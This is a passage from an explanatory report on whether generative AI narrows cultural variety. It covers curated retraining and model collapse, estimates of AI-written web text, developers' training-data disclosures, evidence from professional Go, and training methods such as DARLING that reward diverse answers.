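Now suppose half the picks come from people with the opposite taste, who give abstracts an approval weight of 1.2 and portraits 0.8. After one round, the share of portraits falls slightly, from 50 to 49.6 per cent, and the share of abstracts rises from 20 to 20.3. The shares keep drifting until portraits and abstracts are equally common.

Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, prove a general result of this kind for stronger tastes. In each round, people with one taste make a share q of the picks and people with another make the rest. If the two tastes favour clearly different works, the loop settles on a mixture in which the first group's favourites have a share close to q. The mixture lasts because each group keeps its share of the picks. As abstracts become rarer, their admirers choose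 them more eagerly over everything else on offer, so their share recovers faster.

The proof requires that works neither group especially likes become less common in every round, so it shows only the two groups' favourites surviving. When Falahati and colleagues moved the two favourites closer together in a simulation, the model converged on a compromise instead.

They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with several simulated tastes, each favouring one class of image. Their entropy figures give these effective numbers, out of a possible ten:

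| Who made the picks | Effective number of classes |
|---|---|
| One taste | 1.0 |
| Two tastes, 70% and 30% of picks | 1.0 |
| Two tastes, 60% and 40% | 2.2 |
| Two tastes, 50% each | 3.0 |
| Three tastes, equal shares | 3.9 |
| Four tastes, equal shares | 5.3 |
| Five tastes, equal shares | 5.4 |

More tastes preserved more classes, but the 30 per cent minority did much worse than the theory predicts. A stable 70/30 mixture would have an effective number of 1.8 classes, but the experiment produced almost total collapse. One possible reason is that the main theorem assumes a very large set of options, whereas people can only pick an abstract in the style they prefer if the model offers one. When a style is rare, its share can grow by at most a factor of about Kq per round, where K is the number of options and q is the minority's share of the picks. With three options and a 30 per cent minority,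 that factor is 0.9, so the style dies out even if the people who prefer it always choose it when it is offered. A minority taste may therefore need either many options or a large share of the picks to survive.

Disagreement among raters does not always preserve variety. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) modelled raters' differences as random variation around a shared reward. This variation averages out over many picks, and a model retrained without human data still converges on the works with the highest average approval. Raters who disagree about individual pictures can therefore cause the same collapse as raters who agree, unless they have lasting differences in taste.

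Zhao and colleagues also found that a loop without outside data is unstable. If portraits and landscapes both have a weight of 1.2, both survive, but if the weight for landscapes falls to 1.19, landscapes eventually disappear. When developers mix in a fixed reference collection, a small change in tastes produces only a small change in the result. For small sets of options, their proof requires the reference collection to make up more than (K − 1)/K of the data, the same threshold that Ferbach and colleagues needed.

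### Models that train on one another

Real models also learn from other companies' models. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, describe a network in which each model trains on its own real data and on other models' outputs, with no selection by people. They give conditions for the network to stabilize, based on how much synthetic data each model uses and which models learn from which. They also show that sharing synthetic data makes the models more alike.

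In a simple example, one company has only tragedies and another has only comedies. Each trains its model half on its own plays and half on the other model's output. The models settle where the first writes two-thirds tragedies and the second writes one-third. Each model has become more varied, with an effective number of genres of 1.89 instead of 1, but the two have become much more alike. Their pooled output is still half tragedy and half comedy. Convergence between models therefore need not make the whole body of work less varied, though readers gain less from switching models.

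*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (May 2026) examines how collapse spreads through a network of models that train on one another's outputs. A model collapses if its training data traces back, directly or through other models, to an unstable model, meaning one with no steady outside source of data. In one example, a model trains only on synthetic data but never collapses, because the model that supplies the data learns from stable sources.

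### What depends on the assumptions

Most results on selection assume that each model has unlimited capacity and so reproduces the mixture of selected outputs exactly. The update rule multiplies existing shares, so a style that starts at zero stays at zero however much people would like it. The mathematics rules out new styles by assumption, so it cannot show that retraining prevents them. Real models make mistakes and combine things in ways their training data did not. The mistakes in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment included imaginary jackrabbits, but people might occasionally select a mistake they liked. Limited capacity can also reduce variety, as when the face models stopped generating faces with glasses although nobody had selected against them.

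Ferbach and colleagues also treat every output as competing with every other, so a portrait can displace an abstract. Midjourney, however, offers users four pictures for the same request. A user who asks for an abstract chooses among abstracts, and that choice does not reduce the number of abstracts as long as people keep asking for them. Selection would then narrow the range of abstracts more than the range of styles, and the mix of styles would depend more on what people request than on which pictures they prefer.

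The long-run predictions depend on tastes staying fixed for many rounds. If people tired of portraits as portraits became common, the approval weight for portraits would fall, and the loop could settle on a mixture without any human data. The result for a single round would still hold, because it depends only on people preferring some outputs to others when they choose.

The most important assumption is that no new human work enters the data. Adding such work in every round prevents total collapse in all of these models of selection, but only if it stays independent of the loop. The figure of 2.64 assumes that the human half of the data stays at 50, 30 and 20 per cent in every round. But artists also look at what is popular, and participants in Gautheron and colleagues' drawing experiment made less varied images when they could see popularity counts. If human artists matched the mixture of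 pictures around them, their half of the data would repeat the last round's shares, and the loop would still collapse, at about half the speed.

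## Are the conditions for a compounding loss present today?

Mathematical models of retraining predict a loss of variety that grows with each generation only if three conditions hold. AI output must make up a large share of the training data, people or software must keep selecting that output in the same direction, and the human work must be too scarce or too similar to the output to stop the drift. In late 2026, AI output enters training data and people select it, but most web pages still contain no AI text. Developers disclose too little for anyone to work out how much of their training data is AI output. A feedback loop can also form without retraining if people pick up a model's habits and pass them on.

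### How much of the web AI has written

Common Crawl, a non-profit, regularly archives a large sample of the public web, and many language models are trained partly on it. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million of its pages from 2019 to 2026. They estimate that about 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text generated or edited by a model. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

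Detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text, so the team corrected for both errors. Suppose a detector catches a fraction s of AI pages and wrongly flags a fraction f of human ones. If the true share of AI pages is θ, the share it flags is

θs + (1 − θ)f

Visokay and colleagues estimated f from pages archived before 2022, when hardly any could have contained AI text, and s from test collections of known AI text. They calculated θ from the flags, allowing for different error rates on different kinds of page. Their main detector wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of English-only pages and caught about 72 per cent of fully AI-generated English text. It caught only 36 per cent of AI text in other languages, so the estimate for those languages depends heavily on the correction.

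| Kind of page | Share with AI text, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .org sites | 14.6% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Most central sites | 11.6% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |

A site is central if many well-connected sites link to it. The most central group has a few hundred members, including WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. The two least central groups, which include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, hold about 70 per cent of the pages and account for 79 per cent of the increase since the end of 2021.

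*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, used the same archive and detector but flagged only 10 per cent of English pages from July 2026. Pew did not correct for missed pages, but that explains little of the gap. By the formula above, the detector would still flag about 27 per cent of pages if the true share were 32.8 per cent. Pew probably also set the detector more strictly, since it flagged only about 1 per cent of .com pages from before ChatGPT.

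The answer therefore depends on how much AI involvement a page needs before it counts. Visokay and colleagues count a page that a person wrote and a model edited the same as one that a model wrote. In the rewriting experiments, edited texts kept nearly all their meaning, so the 24 per cent figure probably overstates how many pages contain a model's ideas.

Much of the web also predates ChatGPT. Pew flagged over a third of pages published after ChatGPT's release for AI text. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found a similar share, about 35 per cent, among websites that were new in mid-2025. It also tested six common beliefs about what AI text is doing to the web. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that the data supported only two: the range of meanings had narrowed, and the tone had become more positive.

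### From the web to a training set

A training set can contain a smaller share of AI text than the web does, because developers can use old snapshots, books and licensed archives. If a developer drew equally on every Common Crawl snapshot since 2019, only about 6 per cent of the pages would contain AI text, based on the trend that Visokay and colleagues found. Keeping old data prevented collapse in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments. But a model that has to know about recent events needs recent pages, which have the most AI text.

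Developers also filter web pages before training, but *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) explains that the usual filters look only at a page's text, using signs such as its length, language and estimated quality, and ignore which sites link to it. The low AI share on central sites therefore does not automatically protect a training set from AI text. Developers could favour central sites deliberately, but they have little reason to, since earlier research found that selecting pages this way did not improve models' performance.

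Some filters may even favour AI text. *Gaperon*, a 2025 paper on a family of English and French models, reports that the developers of OLMo 2 used a filter trained to pick out two kinds of text from the general web: model-generated instructions and high-scoring posts from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. A page that reads like a chatbot's explanation should score well on such a filter.

Other filters keep text that a language model can easily predict. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), they retain text that resembles their training data. AI text is unusually predictable, so these filters could let AI pages through more readily than human ones. The same review notes that quality filters trained on Wikipedia and similar pages tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas. These filters can therefore also narrow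 the range of human writing that is kept.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested generated text that people use to sabotage AI crawlers. Quality filters trained on examples could not distinguish this text from genuine writing and scored some of it higher. Sabotage is unusual, but ordinary AI pages also pass filters. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) kept only pages that passed a quality filter designed for training data, then examined sites with at least 15 such pages. Models had written most of the text on 20.9 per cent of the sites archived between January and July 2026, up from 2.0 per cent in late 2022. He and Govindan call this a lower bound because their detector misses text from the newest models.

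A developer who wants to keep a fixed share of human text also has to know which text is human. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that in the experiments where old data prevented collapse, the researchers knew where every item came from, whereas the developer of a large web crawl has to assume that the crawl contains an unknown amount of AI text.

### What developers disclose

Since January 2026, a California law has required developers to publish a summary of their training data, covering twelve kinds of information. Several companies now acknowledge that they train on synthetic data:

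- OpenAI lists it alongside public, partner, user and trainer data in OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, without giving shares.
- Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) mentions "synthetic distilled data". Distillation means training one model on another's output.
- QuillBot, which makes writing software, says its synthetic data came from both its own models and other companies'.

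The training-data summaries are too vague to show how much AI output a model was trained on. The law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic name only broad categories of data, not specific datasets. The legal news site Mondaq reports that the law sets no specific penalty for developers who do not comply.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), also published under the European Union's AI Act, states that the model is not a modification of an earlier one. This means training did not start from an older model's internal numbers, but a new model can still pick up habits from text that older models wrote.

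Researchers sometimes add synthetic text to training data deliberately, and they have good reasons to. *Recycling the Web* (2025) describes having a model improve low-quality pages that filters would discard, then mixing the new versions in equal parts with ordinary web text. Models trained on the mixture performed better overall. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared ways of rephrasing web pages, for example as tutorials, and one version contained more than ten million documents.

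Rephrasing starts with a human page, so it probably preserves much of the variety in subject matter. It may even add some by using pages that would otherwise have been discarded. It is less likely to preserve variety in wording, because one model writes half of the text, and in the rewriting experiments models usually made style more uniform.

### People's picks in the training data

The theory of selection depends on approved outputs, in particular, returning to training. This already happens within the development of a single model, as when Anthropic tunes each model on human reviewers' ratings of its responses. The theory extends this from one generation of models to the next.

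Image generation offers the clearest evidence of that step. The training portion of JourneyDB, the public dataset of pictures that Midjourney users chose to enlarge, has about 4.2 million images. McCormack, Llano Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) published over 500,000 prompts by Midjourney users, with a separate file of prompts whose images someone had enlarged. Anyone can therefore train a model on what Midjourney's users liked. People had already trained Openjourney, a free image generator, on Midjourney pictures. When it came out, The Decoder noted that, according to Midjourney's moderators, developers would need users' permission to train on their images.

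Midjourney comes close to describing the whole loop in its *AB2013 Documentation* (2026), which lists data from its users, synthetic data that it generates internally, and people's ratings and preferences. The company does not disclose whether the enlarged pictures themselves train later models, or what share they make up of the billions of images, texts and other items in its datasets. If that share is small, the theory predicts only a modest shift towards users' favourites.

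### A loop through people

Models can also influence later work through the people who make it. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that people absorb a model's ways of writing and reasoning and carry them into conversations with other people. They cite research showing that voice assistants lead people to soften their accents or speak in more socially approved ways. They suggest that people who never use a model may still be affected, because we tend to match the tone of whatever we are replying to.

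It is harder to show that people write differently when no AI is helping them. Pew found that em dashes were about twice as frequent on web pages as in 2023, and that phrases of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" had nearly tripled. But models wrote many of those pages, so the increase could come entirely from them. The rise in AI-favoured words that Juzek measured in the news could have the same cause. The month-long ChatGPT experiment is stronger evidence, because former users still gave more similar answers when working alone, but it followed only 31 of them.

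If people's tastes shift towards what models produce, selection could become stronger with each round. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, added this to the theory of curated retraining. In each round, users pick the outputs that best match their taste, the developer retrains the model on those picks, and then

new taste = (1 − a) × old taste + a × average output of the new model

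where a is the speed at which people adapt. (The full model also keeps tastes within a fixed range.)

Suppose 60 per cent of a model's pictures are portraits and 40 per cent are landscapes, and users like both equally. If users' tastes stayed fixed, that split would last. But if their tastes move a fifth of the way towards the model's output after every round, they come to like portraits slightly more because portraits are more common, choose them slightly more often, and then see even more of them. When users have many pictures to choose from, portraits can make up 91 per cent of the output after ten rounds.

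Wei and colleagues prove that, without human data, any item that starts with a large enough lead can end up as the only one left. With enough human data, the loop has only one possible outcome, wherever it starts. In the example, if half of each round's training data kept the original 60–40 mixture, portraits would settle at 67 per cent.

The drift in tastes is an assumption, and tastes could move the other way. People who have seen a thousand portraits may start to want a landscape, which would push the mixture back towards balance. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that biased writing assistants can shift people's opinions, but tastes in pictures may not behave like opinions. Their own experiments used small image models and GPT-2, so they tested the mathematics but not how people's tastes change.

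### Why a culture needs unusual results

Even if variety is falling, somebody might ask what a society loses when its average work is good. One answer comes from a model that the anthropologist Joseph Henrich published in 2004 to explain how skills build up over generations. It works as follows:

1. Each learner finds the most skilled person they can and tries to copy them.
2. Most copies fall short. The most common result is worse than the original by an amount α, the learning error.
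3. Results vary, with a spread of β. A few learners do better than the person they copied, by luck or because they tried something different.
4. The next generation copies the best of those learners. Most fall short again, but of a higher standard.

The model assumes that results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. With N learners, the best result in each generation exceeds the previous best, on average, by

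β(ln N + 0.577) − α

Skill accumulates if its average change is positive and disappears if that change is negative. A larger population and a wider spread of results both help because they make an exceptional result more likely. A wider spread also produces more bad results, but these do no lasting harm because nobody copies them.

Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, added AI to this model. They assumed that AI reduces both the learning error and the spread, and compared using it as a complement, where people ask for advice but do most of the work, with using it as a substitute, where AI produces most of the work. In the main comparison, complement use cut the error by 20 per cent and the spread by 5 per cent, while substitute use halved both.

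These figures show what that means for a skill with α = 4 and β = 1 among 100 learners who all work in the same way:

| Result compared with the person copied | No AI | Complement | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average learner | −3.4 | −2.7 | −1.7 |
| Best learner | +1.2 | +1.7 | +0.6 |

The average learner does best by letting AI do the work (substitute use), but the best learner then advances the least. Over ten generations, the highest skill would rise by 6 points with substitute use, 12 without AI and 17 when AI complements the learner's own work. In Zhong and colleagues' own simulations, substitute users were ahead at first, but complement users overtook them after 18 generations.

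People in the simulations also tended to adopt the habits of others who did better. In a single mixed population, substitute use always took over, because it helped each user at once and harmed everyone later. Doshi and Hauser saw the same dilemma in their story experiment. Complement use could become dominant when people learned mostly within separate groups, since groups that kept more variation eventually did better.

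The result depends on how much AI reduces the spread, which Zhong and colleagues assumed and did not measure. For a harder skill, with α = 6, the best learner without AI would fall 0.8 points short of the previous best in each generation, and the skill would slowly die out. Using AI as a complement would turn that loss into a gain of 0.1 points. AI advice could therefore preserve some skills that a community would otherwise be too small to keep alive.

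Henrich's model also measures skill on a single scale, so its variation is the spread between good and bad results. It does not directly measure how many kinds of work there are. The argument fits boat-building or medicine better than poetry, where neither of two excellent poems need be better than the other. It applies to the arts to the extent that good new styles begin as unusual attempts that others then copy. In Zhong and colleagues' version, AI only helps people copy one another. If AI systems made discoveries of their own, the best result could keep improving even as people's results grew more alike.

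### Has any model family lost variety?

AI output now enters training sets by accident, through the web, and by design, as developers have confirmed. People's preferences also shape what models learn, though the evidence that the outputs they pick carry over from one generation of models to the next comes mainly from images. The evidence is weakest that human work has become too scarce to stop the drift. About three-quarters of archived pages still have no AI text, and older snapshots have almost none. It is less clear whether the human work remains independent, since nobody has measured how much of today's unaided writing reflects patterns in AI text.

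The comparison of 25 measures across five model families found that newer models were more repetitive than older ones in the same family on most measures. But developers change a model's data, size and tuning together, and tuning alone can narrow its answers. Nobody has shown that a deployed family lost variety because its newer models trained on output from older ones.

A developer could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one on text from before 2022 and the other on a recent crawl of the same size, and comparing them before any tuning. The recent crawl would also cover different subjects, so it would help to train a third model on recent pages that a detector had classified as human-written. The companies that could afford this experiment at full scale have not published such a test.

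## When does AI widen variety?

Professional Go players have trained with superhuman AI for almost a decade, so researchers have a longer record of its effects on them than on people who write or draw with generative models. Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and similar programs became available to the public the next year. Professionals have since played better moves and left the known sequences earlier in their games, but their openings as a group have changed much less.

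### Better and newer moves in Go

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.86 million moves, all from the first sixty moves of professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021. To measure the quality of each move, they had KataGo, another superhuman program, estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move KataGo would have made. The score is 100 minus the gap between the two estimates, so a move that leaves a 47 per cent chance when KataGo's would have left 50 per cent scores 97.

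They measured a game's novelty by finding the first move that produced a sequence no earlier game in the archive had followed, then subtracting that move's number from 60. A game that first departs from known sequences at move 10 therefore scores 50.

Quality had hardly changed in 66 years, but it rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory. Novelty jumped too, although it normally falls over time, because every recorded game leaves fewer sequences untried. The table compares moves with ordinary moves from before superhuman AI, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game:

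| | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

A new move used to cost a professional about 0.6 percentage points of winning chance compared with other moves. Afterwards it cost about 0.1.

Players might simply have memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues therefore left out every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 per cent of the total, and still found that quality had improved. New moves that differed from KataGo's choice came earlier in the game than before. The team also added to the archive 600,000 moves that an AI program had played against itself, dated just before 2016 so that moves copied from those games would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

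Shin and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the novelty and whether the novelty caused the better play. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment on quality of play, in which Korean army players without access to the new programs did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

### The same openings, played differently

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, used the same archive to measure diversity as the effective number of openings in each period, defining an opening by the first two moves. The data covered 118,348 games between people, played from 1600 to 2024. This number reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's victory, and rose moderately when AI programs arrived. The mix of openings changed unusually fast around 2018, but in the latest years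 it was changing no faster than before AlphaGo. No new family of openings appeared.

Players can produce more new sequences without using a wider range of openings. Shin and colleagues' index compares whole sequences, so a corner pattern copied from a program counts as new if the moves around it differ. Two moves summarize an opening only coarsely, but Beheim also found no new clusters when he mapped the first fifty.

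There is good evidence that players copied AI. *PGD* (2022), a dataset of professional games, shows that players' agreement with AI's preferred moves rose steeply after 2016 in the first fifty moves and much less later in the game, where the paper notes that imitation is harder. But human play had been approaching the programs' play for a long time. Brinkmann and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, cite a replay of 300 years of matches in which a program like AlphaGo's successor agreed with the human players increasingly often, with a steep increase from 2017.

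Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, looked beyond the opening and measured how strongly the fate of each part of the board depended on the others in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This interdependence began to rise around 2008, when programs were much weaker, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its level in earlier decades. Professionals now leave more of the board unresolved at once, as the programs do. The finding concerns the average game, so it does not show whether games differ more from one another.

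Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, followed 52,000 chess players for more than five years on Lichess, a free website where a program will point out the mistakes in a finished game. Using 42 updates to the site as natural experiments, they concluded that the AI feedback made play less diverse across the population, because everyone was learning from the same source.

AI may not be the main reason for Go's narrow openings, however. Beheim found that openings were most varied in the early 1980s, when about half as many people played as today, in many small communities. Diversity fell as players joined a few large networks. The internet could have caused this decline even without superhuman Go programs.

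### Imitation and search

The two kinds of training behind these programs help explain where the new moves came from. A program that learns by imitation becomes more likely to do what people did. The 2016 version of AlphaGo learned partly in this way, from human games. AlphaGo Zero, its successor, started with only the rules:

1. The program plays against itself, trying out continuations before each move.
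2. The rules decide who won.
3. Training makes the moves that looked best in those trials more probable, and uses the results to improve the program's forecasts of who will win.
4. The improved program plays the next games.

Gobet and Sala (2019), in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, report that AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against an earlier version of AlphaGo that had defeated the world's leading professionals. Moves are judged by whether they win, not by whether people approve of them, so a strange move survives if it wins. In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human would choose once in 10,000.

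In 2026, AI systems that had learned from existing mathematics also solved problems that had been open for decades, so learning from the past does not by itself prevent a system from producing something new. Because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how familiar it looks, a system can search far from anything people have written and still find out whether it has succeeded.

People can adopt such discoveries and keep them. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people learned from earlier players how to solve a problem. Only one person in 600 found a certain counterintuitive strategy alone. When researchers put three trained programs among the first generation of players, the strategy spread and lasted through four later all-human generations.

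An outside test produces novelty more reliably than it produces diversity. If one answer is better than the rest, every good search will end up with it. AlphaZero, a related program that taught itself chess, settled on many of the openings people already preferred, in roughly the same proportions. Variety lasts longer where several answers are about equally good and the search is designed to find more than one. *Diversifying AI* (2023) describes a set of AlphaZero players trained to differ from one another. Across 3,233 standard chess openings, they chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position when they searched as deeply as they had in training. When they searched 250 times as deeply, the average fell to 1.65.

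### Does art have an outside test?

Some arts have partial tests of quality. A building has to stand up, and a crossword has to have a solution. These tests can rule out failures, but they can't separate a wonderful building from a dull one. A novel that people still read after a century has passed a harder test, though that test still depends on readers' judgment.

Without an outside test, developers have to use people's approval, which familiarity can influence. Suppose a base model writes one kind of story half the time and another kind once in 10,000 times. For the two to become equally common, tuning must multiply the rare story's odds relative to the common one by 5,000. Under the tuning formula from earlier, with a penalty of β = 0.1, that takes a reward advantage of 0.85, which means that raters choose the rare story about 70 per cent of the time. If raters also give the common story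 the familiarity bonus from the earlier example, the rare story's quality has to be 1.7 points higher, so raters who judged quality alone would choose it about 85 per cent of the time. A familiar Go move gets no such bonus, because the final score does not depend on how familiar the move looked.

Approval is also measured too early. If people warm to unusual designs only after seeing them repeatedly, as the research that Boussioux and colleagues cite suggests, a reward model trained on first impressions will give low scores to work that audiences would later have liked. New artistic styles therefore depend more on people who are willing to publish, fund or copy something before most of the audience likes it.

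Artists probably would not benefit from a test as strict as winning a game. Beheim points out that Go programs ignore elegance and excitement, and that data analysis has improved performance in professional basketball and baseball while making shooting and batting strategies less varied. A single measure of success can narrow a field even when it doesn't measure popularity.

### The variance paradox

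Ghafouri (2025), in *The Variance Paradox*, argues that models can narrow each field and still make culture as a whole more inventive. The argument runs as follows:

1. Models favour probable outputs, and users accept them too readily, so work within each field grows more alike.
2. The standardised work is easier for outsiders to understand, because it has lost much of its specialist language.
3. People can therefore combine ideas from different fields more cheaply.
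4. Variety falls at first and later recovers through these combinations, but only if people choose and rework what the model gives them.

A screenwriter, for instance, could put the characters of a science-fiction epic into the structure of a classic western. Each script might follow a standard pattern and still be a new mixture.

AI could widen variety by making it easier to combine ideas from different fields, but only if this outweighs any loss of ideas within each field. Suppose ten fields have 100 ideas each. There are 45 pairs of fields, and each pair allows 10,000 combinations of one idea from each field, or 450,000 in total. If models halve the number of ideas in every field, only 112,500 combinations remain. But if people could previously try 1 per cent of combinations and can now try 10 per cent, the number they try rises from 4,500 to 11,250. In this example, the number tried rises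 only if the share people can try more than quadruples.

Ghafouri responds similarly to the worry about lost ideas, arguing that people have enough ideas but too few ways to navigate them. Nobody has measured either quantity, and Ghafouri's framework comes with no new data.

The evidence that AI narrows variety within fields, at least in style, is stronger than the evidence that this narrowing leads to invention across them. Youngblood and colleagues' review cites a model that combined the content of scientific papers with their authors' networks and predicted hypotheses that no individual scientist was well placed to find. This supports the idea that AI can link distant fields, but the model did so without first making anyone's work more uniform. The claim that standardisation causes later inventiveness remains a theory. Ghafouri's historical example, the printing press, cannot settle whether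 it does, because printing also put far more texts into circulation.

Ghafouri says his theory fails if novelty falls without recovering, or if it rises at once without first falling. The first condition is hard to apply because he sets no limit on how long recovery may take. The second seems to describe Go, where novelty jumped as soon as the programs arrived. But his theory concerns generative models, and Go programs compete to win instead of imitating typical play. On the art platform that Zhou and Lee studied, average novelty fell while peak novelty rose, so whether the theory fails there depends on which of these it is about.

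### Newcomers

AI could also widen cultural variety by helping people take part who lack training, money or fluency in a major language. On the platform that Zhou and colleagues studied, work that extended the range of subjects came from a broader group of artists after Stable Diffusion appeared, and inexperienced authors on Amazon were among the keenest users of AI. Neither finding shows whether many people with little money, or whose first language is not widely spoken, have begun publishing.

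Even when AI is free, people do not use it equally. On Lichess, 71 per cent of players did not ask for AI feedback on any of their first 50 games. Stronger players asked more often and made better use of the feedback, and Riedl and Bogert found that it widened the gap in skill. Youngblood and colleagues report that professional artists get more out of the same AI systems than other people do.

Newcomers' effect on variety depends on how they use the tools. Suppose a site has 1,000 works spread equally over ten kinds, and newcomers using AI add another 1,000. If 900 of these belong to one existing kind and the other 100 are spread over ten new kinds, the number of kinds doubles. But the effective number of kinds falls from 10 to about 7.1, because a single kind now makes up half the works. The site contains more unusual work, but a visitor who picks at random is less likely to come across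 any of the other nine original kinds.

Language poses a similar problem. Autocomplete can help someone write in English for a much larger audience, but in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment it also moved Indian writers towards American ways of writing. Newcomers add less variety to a culture if the tool that helps them reach an audience also makes their work less distinctive.

### Avoiding the sound of AI

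Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento, argues that globalisation has reduced some large-scale measures of variety, such as the number of languages, while new small-scale cultures have kept emerging. His comments are part of the debate in *Bland new world* (2026), a Nature feature on whether AI is making people think alike. Liu Xia (2026) summarised the feature in *AI与人* ("AI and People") for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*.

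These gains and losses are hard to compare. Two online subcultures that share a language may differ much less than two languages do. Counting new groups could therefore hide a loss of disparity, the degree to which groups differ from one another.

Liu adds that culture resists excessive uniformity because people want to be distinctive, especially when they fear that readers will mistake their writing for a machine's. Liu says that more and more people deliberately avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI, but gives no figures. If the habit is common, it has not stopped the spread of AI phrasings that Pew measured on the web. It could even shrink people's vocabulary if thousands of writers drop the same words.

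The wish to stand out also conflicts with the wish to succeed, as in Gautheron and colleagues' drawing experiment. Beliefs about AI can lead people to take more risks or to conform more. Youngblood and colleagues cite research in which musicians felt less judged and so took more risks when they thought they were improvising with an AI, even when the hidden partner was human. They also cite research in which people conformed more when they believed their partner was an AI.

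### What the widening cases have in common

AI is most likely to widen variety when it brings a group something its members aren't already giving one another. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment, AI ideas interrupted chains of people who were copying each other, whereas writers who would otherwise have worked alone became more alike. It also matters whether ideas are carried forward. Youngblood and colleagues describe networks in which participants rewrote each other's stories over several generations. AI-only networks began with the most varied stories, but networks of people and AI agents later overtook them, apparently because people kept the characters and threads that the AI agents dropped.

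For AI to widen variety, its unusual results also have to be selected. In Go and mathematics, a win or a valid proof is enough for that. In the arts, somebody has to choose the odd result over the fluent one, so widening depends on how much of the choosing people do themselves and on whether their tastes differ.

Finally, the people involved need to draw on different sources. Go had an outside test and expert players who went beyond the programs' suggestions, and their moves became more novel. But the players belonged to a few large networks and trained with programs that chose similar moves, and their range of openings stayed narrower than in the 1970s.

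## What restores variety, and what does it cost?

Developers, users, toolmakers and governments can all help restore variety. Methods that act on the model recover much of the variety it loses in tuning, usually with little loss of quality. Experiments with writers suggest that more variety survives when people supply the ideas themselves. Cultural policy could have a wider effect than any of these, but there is the least evidence on whether it increases variety.

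### Rewarding answers for being different

Ordinary tuning scores each answer by itself, so the tenth river metaphor earns as much as the first. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, changed this with a training method called DARLING:

1. The model answers the same request eight times.
2. A reward model scores the quality of each answer.
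3. Another program, trained on people's judgements, decides which answers mean the same thing.
4. Each answer's diversity score is the share of the other seven that differ from it.
5. Training multiplies quality by diversity, then makes answers with an above-average product more probable.

Suppose six of the eight answers compare time to a river, and the other two each use a different comparison. The river answers score 0.8 for quality and the others 0.6.

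| | Quality | Diversity | Product | Quality relative to average | Product relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each river answer | 0.8 | 2/7 = 0.29 | 0.23 | +0.05 | −0.09 |
| Each unusual answer | 0.6 | 7/7 = 1 | 0.60 | −0.15 | +0.28 |

Training on the product of the scores makes rivers rarer, whereas training on quality alone would make them more common. The effect weakens as unusual answers spread. If there were only two kinds of answer and a share s were rivers, the average reward would be 0.8(1 − s) for a river and 0.6s for the alternative. These are equal when s is 57 per cent, so both kinds remain. Because the scores are multiplied, an answer of almost no quality also gets almost no reward, however strange it is.

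The team trained two of Meta's Llama models on 10,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots. They then counted how many different answers each model gave when given the same request repeatedly, and had GPT-4o judge its answers against a reference model's.

| | Different answers per request | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| After training on quality alone | 2.08 | 48.7% |
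| After DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, before | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| After training on quality alone | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| After DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% |

Quality probably rose because a model that tries more approaches during training finds more good ones to learn from. On competition maths, at least one of 128 attempts was correct 8 to 10 percentage points more often than after training on quality alone.

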